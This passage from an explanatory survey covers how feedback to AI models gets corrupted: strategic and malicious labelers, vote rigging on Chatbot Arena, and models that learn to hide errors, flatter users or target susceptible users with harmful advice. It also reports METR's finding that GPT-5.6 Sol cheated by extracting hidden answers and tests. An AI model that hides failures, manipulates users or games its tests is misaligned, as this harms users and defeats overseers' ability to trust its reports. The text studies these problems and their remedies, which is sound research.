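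In Hao and Duan's model, taking the median doesn't make labelers honest, because they want the developer to use their reports and so do best by saying whatever the others say. Kleine Buening and colleagues' labelers care about how the model turns out, so they have no reason to copy one another. A contractor hoping for more work may be more like Hao and Duan's labelers, but the hotel owner cares about how the model turns out. He could rate honestly on every other subject and lie only about hotels, and his ratings would lose little weight if hotels rarely came up.

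Hao and Duan's method also depends on eventually learning the correct answer, which may never happen when people have different tastes. Hao and Duan tested it in simulations with randomly generated preferences, so the results don't show how real labelers would respond.

Other researchers have designed payments to make honesty worthwhile, often by extending Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, which charge people for the harm their reports cause others. In the hotel example, the owner gains 0.01 from his false ratings and the other labelers lose 8, so if these amounts were in pounds, he would have to pay £8 to gain a penny. But developers normally pay labelers rather than charge them, and they would have to know how much money each outcome is worth to each labeler. Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical, and Hao and Duan cite complicated billing as a problem.

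### Malicious labelers

Payments and weights work only on labelers who value what they stand to lose. Someone who wants the model to fail might willingly pay £8 to ruin it. Researchers who study corrupted preference data therefore look for training methods that still work reasonably well when an adversary, whatever its motives, controls a limited share of the data. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe some studies in which the adversary can only reverse labelers' choices and another in which it can also alter the answers being compared.

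This approach works better against a small group of saboteurs than against a workforce whose members all shade their ratings slightly. If everyone shades their ratings, the whole dataset may be corrupted, so a guarantee that covers corruption in 5% of the data doesn't apply. A strategyproof method allows every labeler to be strategic, but its guarantee assumes that they will be honest if lying gains them nothing. The median also limits the influence of a small malicious group, because a few extreme weights can't move it outside the range of weights that the other labelers report.

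### Votes on a public leaderboard

Very little is known about how often paid labelers rate strategically. The work described so far consists of theorems and simulations rather than studies of paid labelers at work. Many labelers may have little reason to rate strategically if they provide only a small share of the data and don't care how the model turns out. They might be more interested in finishing quickly or pleasing whoever checks their work.

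The evidence is better for public leaderboards, where volunteers do the rating. On Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator, now called Arena, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these votes into ratings. Developers can also obtain some of the votes, so strategic votes could influence how models are trained.

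A high rank is good publicity for a developer, and outsiders can have a financial interest too. Polymarket, a betting site, has taken bets on which model would top the leaderboard on a particular day.

Hiding the models' names makes it harder to vote for a favourite, but not impossible. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that an attacker can identify, with more than 95% accuracy, which model wrote an answer. In an offline simulation without bot protection or other defences, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings.

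That figure counts only votes on the model the attacker wants to promote. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, note that any one model appears in only about 1% of new comparisons, so an attacker who waited for that model to appear might have to go through more than 10,000 comparisons to raise it by one place.

Min and colleagues found a faster method. The formula fits all the ratings together, so an attacker can help a model by voting against a close rival, even when the model isn't in the comparison. They simulated this using about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank. In one simulation, rigging raised a small model by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by only one.

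Both studies used simulations to avoid contaminating the real leaderboard, so they show what an attacker might achieve but not that anyone has done it. Min and colleagues told the operator about the threat in September 2024. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operator added a filter in September 2025 that removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it began applying its vote filters more consistently, which changed the rankings only slightly. The changelog entries don't give the number of votes removed. A careful attacker could also mix rigged votes with honest ones to try to avoid detection.

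A few votes can decide a ranking even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, could change which model came first. The Decoder reported that the figure was 2.74% for MT-bench, which used expert raters and carefully constructed prompts. An attacker can't delete other people's votes, but these results show how narrow the lead at the top can be.

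### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can improve its leaderboard position even when every voter is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before releasing one. Meta tested 27 ahead of its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

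Every rating includes some luck, so the best of several ratings tends to be too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can pick the higher score benefits from luck. If 27 equally good versions each had a margin of error of 21 points either way, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average.

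How much developers gain in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues' paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in. It also said that any developer could test several versions, capacity permitting, and that it published scores only for publicly available models.

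The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the operator's first public replies avoided the main issue, that companies could hide their lower scores. In September 2025, Arena began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before release, until the model received enough new votes.

New votes remove the advantage from luck, but the developer will still have released the version that voters liked best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will produce models that score well on the leaderboard without being better in general. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test based on similar prompts, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only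 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the model's answers by as much.

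## What happens when the model being trained games its feedback?

Honest labelers can still give false feedback. They judge a model by what they see and how they feel about it, and the model influences both. If a travel assistant claims to have booked a hotel, a customer who can't see that the booking failed will sincerely give it a good rating. Training on that rating makes the assistant more likely to make false claims. This can happen without the model intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour received high ratings.

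### Raters who see part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what a model learns from RLHF when raters see only part of its work. In one example, an assistant installs two pieces of software, and the second installation may fail. The rater sees only a log of messages, and the assistant can keep a failed installation out of the log by suppressing error messages.

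Suppose the first installation is worth 1 to the user. A successful second installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more, because users dislike it. When the log shows only the first installation, the rater thinks the assistant is equally likely to have skipped the second or hidden its failure. These outcomes are worth 1 and −5, so the rater's estimate is their average, −2.

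| What happened | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The second installation succeeded | 11 | 11 |
| It failed and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stopped after the first installation | 1 | −2 |

If the second installation succeeds half the time, an assistant that leaves errors visible is worth 3.5 on average, and raters estimate this correctly. An assistant that suppresses errors is worth only 3, but raters estimate 4.5. RLHF will therefore teach the assistant to hide its errors, even though every rater has honestly reported a sensible estimate. With these numbers, hiding errors gets a higher rating unless raters are more than 83% sure that a failure has been hidden when they see no error.

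Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A model shows it if raters overestimate its work more, and rate it more highly, than they would the truly best model's work. In the example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5.

They call the opposite problem overjustification, where a model gives up real value so that raters won't underestimate it. They compare this to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could summarise the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning, but uses the whole hour to go through the work in detail. The adviser learns more about what the student did, but the student gets no help with what to do next.

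Suspicious raters can cause overjustification. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the first. If raters are 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, they will value stopping at −4.4, although its true value is 1. Trying the second installation with errors visible is worth −2.5, and raters can see that. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because doing so shows raters that it isn't hiding a failure.

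Raters who trust the assistant wouldn't solve this, because the assistant would then learn to try the installation and hide the error. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while trying with errors suppressed produces either the same log or a visible success. Trying therefore gets a higher average rating than stopping whatever the raters believe, so RLHF can't teach this assistant to stop.

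Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The gap between a model's apparent and true value is its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. A model that looks better than the best one but is worse has a larger gap, so its overestimate must be larger (deceptive inflation), its underestimate must be smaller (overjustification), or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

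Raters who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would be right on average even if they saw nothing. But its behaviour changes during training, so they would have to keep revising their beliefs about it.

### Choosing whom to ask

Collecting all the ratings before training starts limits how far the model can influence them. If the developer keeps collecting feedback as the model changes, the model's behaviour also affects what it will learn to aim for next. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studied learners that find out what their goal is while already pursuing it.

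In the main example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine and treats the first parent's answer as final. It is easier to succeed in banking, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the goal is to be a banker and 1 if it is to be a doctor. Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | What the child can do by choosing whom to ask | Type of learning process |
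|---|---|---|
| Both would name the same career, but the child doesn't know which | Find out the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, whatever the other would say | Sometimes change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banking and the father medicine, and the child knows this | Pick the answer | Riggable |

A learning process is unriggable if the learner's actions cannot change, on average, which goal it learns. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the learner's actions can reveal but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still fail badly.

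Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The program will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

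Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple programs on a grid of 12 squares. A program earned 10 points for reaching a pile of money if the goal was banking, or 1 point for reaching a stethoscope if the goal was medicine, and it lost 0.1 points for every move. The parents stood on other squares, with the father nearer than the mother. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

The ordinary learner adopted the answer of the first parent it reached. If it asked neither, it counted each goal as half right. A second, "counterfactual" learner pursued whatever goal the mother would name if it went to her.

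| What the learners knew beforehand | What the ordinary learner did | Its score by its own count | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say banking, the father medicine | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say medicine | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Every combination was equally likely | Asked the father, then followed his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

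In the first row, the ordinary learner wasted four moves asking a question whose answer it already knew, because banking would become its goal only after it heard the answer "banking". In the second row, it avoided the question because the answer would have made the money worthless to it. In the third row, it asked the father because he was closer.

The counterfactual learner avoids these mistakes because nothing it does can change what the mother would have said. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of telling a program to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The program could write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the program on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

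This remedy requires someone to define in advance what counts as asking and what counts as a parent. It also conflicts with letting people correct what the program learns while it is running. The program can influence those people, so a learning process that allows such corrections will almost certainly be riggable. A developer who wants to correct mistakes later therefore has to accept some risk that the program will influence the corrections.

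### Training on simulated approval

Language models can learn to influence their raters even without the planning that these grid programs did. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) showed this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, on the approval of simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies.

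In each round, the researchers selected the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then trained the model to produce more replies like the best and fewer like the worst. They used the new model for the next round. The study's first version, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), lists 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

| Setting | What tended to earn a good rating | What the model learned to do |
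|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Bookings | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | Claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Persuading the user to take the risk, which then went well | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

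The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, and this behaviour became more extreme as training continued. In the booking setting, users, like Lang and colleagues' raters, couldn't see the error message. In the therapy setting, users saw the whole reply and liked it, so showing them more of the model's work would not have helped.

At first, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which most users rated sound advice higher. The model could read notes about each user, including personality traits. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

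One pair of prompts described the same restaurant owner, who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to help him explore the causes. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and urged him to assert his dominance.

A small minority of susceptible users is enough to make harmful encouragement raise the average rating, provided that the model can identify them. Suppose such encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by 0.5. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.48, while encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.01. That gain is tiny, but it doesn't require lowering anyone else's rating.

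Further experiments, in which half of the users were susceptible, suggested that the model could learn to target the susceptible ones based on arbitrary traits or subtle differences in their first messages. It could also identify them from a second message when the first gave no clue. In some of these experiments, it was slightly worse at identifying them.

Simulated users aren't good evidence of how often real people would reward such replies. The setting with risky choices was especially artificial, since users who took the risk always had a good experience. But Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter if even a small fraction of real users give such feedback. Paid labelers are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

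### A sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

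OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users' response seemed positive, a decision it later called wrong. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

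The trial with users was a poor check on the new training signal because it relied on some of the same evidence. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in the trial. The expert testers didn't have this problem because they compared the model's behaviour with how OpenAI wanted it to behave.

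In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Waiting for later feedback would clearly help with some falsehoods, since a traveller who arrives at a hotel will find out whether the booking exists. It may help less with advice about how to live, because months of conversation with a chatbot could change what a user finds satisfying.

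### Automated scores

Developers can replace human raters with automated scores, such as tests that check whether a program works. The model then has no rater to flatter, but it can still pass a test without doing the task. If it is asked for a program that sorts lists, it could write one that only stores the expected answers for the ten lists in the test. If training rewards this, the model learns to do it, which is called reward hacking, instead of learning to write a program that sorts.

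METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found such behaviour in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

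METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
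| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these methods measures how well the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, while counting it as success assumes that the model could. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

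METR instead relied on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those test results and reviewed METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The evaluation doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol came to cheat, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often models cheat. But developers who train on automated scores face the same scoring problem. Suppose a model can solve a task honestly 60% of the time, while a shortcut always passes the test. If a checker gives zero to the shortcuts it catches, it has to catch more than 40% of them for training to favour honest work. Reward hacking is hardest to prevent on the tasks where the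 model has most to learn. If the model can solve a task honestly only 5% of the time, the checker has to catch more than 95% of shortcuts.

### What raters and filters can fix

A developer can reduce the first problem, that raters see only part of the work, by showing them more. This takes time, so raters may be able to inspect only a sample in full. Lang and colleagues tested another approach, a training method that accounts for what raters can't see. If the method includes the fact that a silent log made the rater guess, it can infer from the rating what the rater would have thought of each possibility.

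Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it produced the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed errors, so the ratings couldn't show whether raters valued success with errors suppressed more or less than success without. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings had left a similar ambiguity in that case.

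The method also requires knowing what each rater believes after seeing each log. The researchers could specify these beliefs for simulated raters, and small mistakes about them cause only small errors if the ratings leave no ambiguity. But real raters may not have such precise beliefs, and showing them the missing error message could be easier than modelling how they interpret its absence.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies for the second problem, raters who reward harmful replies. First, they mixed examples from standard safety training into every round, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data.

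They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. For example, when a user couldn't get a film festival pass because of a system error, the model suggested that watching so many subtitled films might be tiring.

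The filter removed the lies it detected but missed the discouragement, so the remaining feedback still rewarded avoiding the subject of the error. Even in the therapy and political settings, where the filter removed much of the harmful material, the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

### Checks kept out of training

Developers can also keep some tests out of training and use them only to judge the finished model. For the program that sorts lists, ten new lists would expose a model that had stored the old answers. This works only if the model can't access the new lists, and developers can't assume that, since GPT-5.6 Sol has tried to reveal hidden tests.

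The tests also have to cover the situations where the model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues gave their models two standard tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The model that targeted 2% of users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10, compared with 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12 before training (lower is better). None of the tests included the notes it had used to choose its targets. Adding safety examples improved the therapy model's scores but did little to stop its harmful advice, so a developer who relied on these tests might have thought the remedy had worked.

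Williams and colleagues suggest examining conversations like those used in training, which would include the susceptible users. Outside testers usually can't do this because they don't have the training prompts. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

Held-out tests become less reliable if a developer keeps using them to choose between models, just as the best of several leaderboard scores is likely to be partly due to luck. Suppose a test misses one sycophantic model in ten, and a developer tests 20 versions that are all sycophantic. If the errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one version will pass.

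Some developers also exclude a source of information from training so that they can still use it to monitor the model. METR praises OpenAI for not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. METR worries that such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. Detecting fewer problems would then no longer be reassuring.

OpenAI detected and reported overt misbehaviour, and METR takes this as a sign that some of OpenAI's practices work. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because METR didn't compare the model with one that OpenAI had trained against its reasoning. A developer can still act on reasoning that it keeps out of training. If the reasoning shows that a model has found the expected answers to a task, the developer can move the answers out of reach and correct the score without penalising the model for writing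 down what it did.
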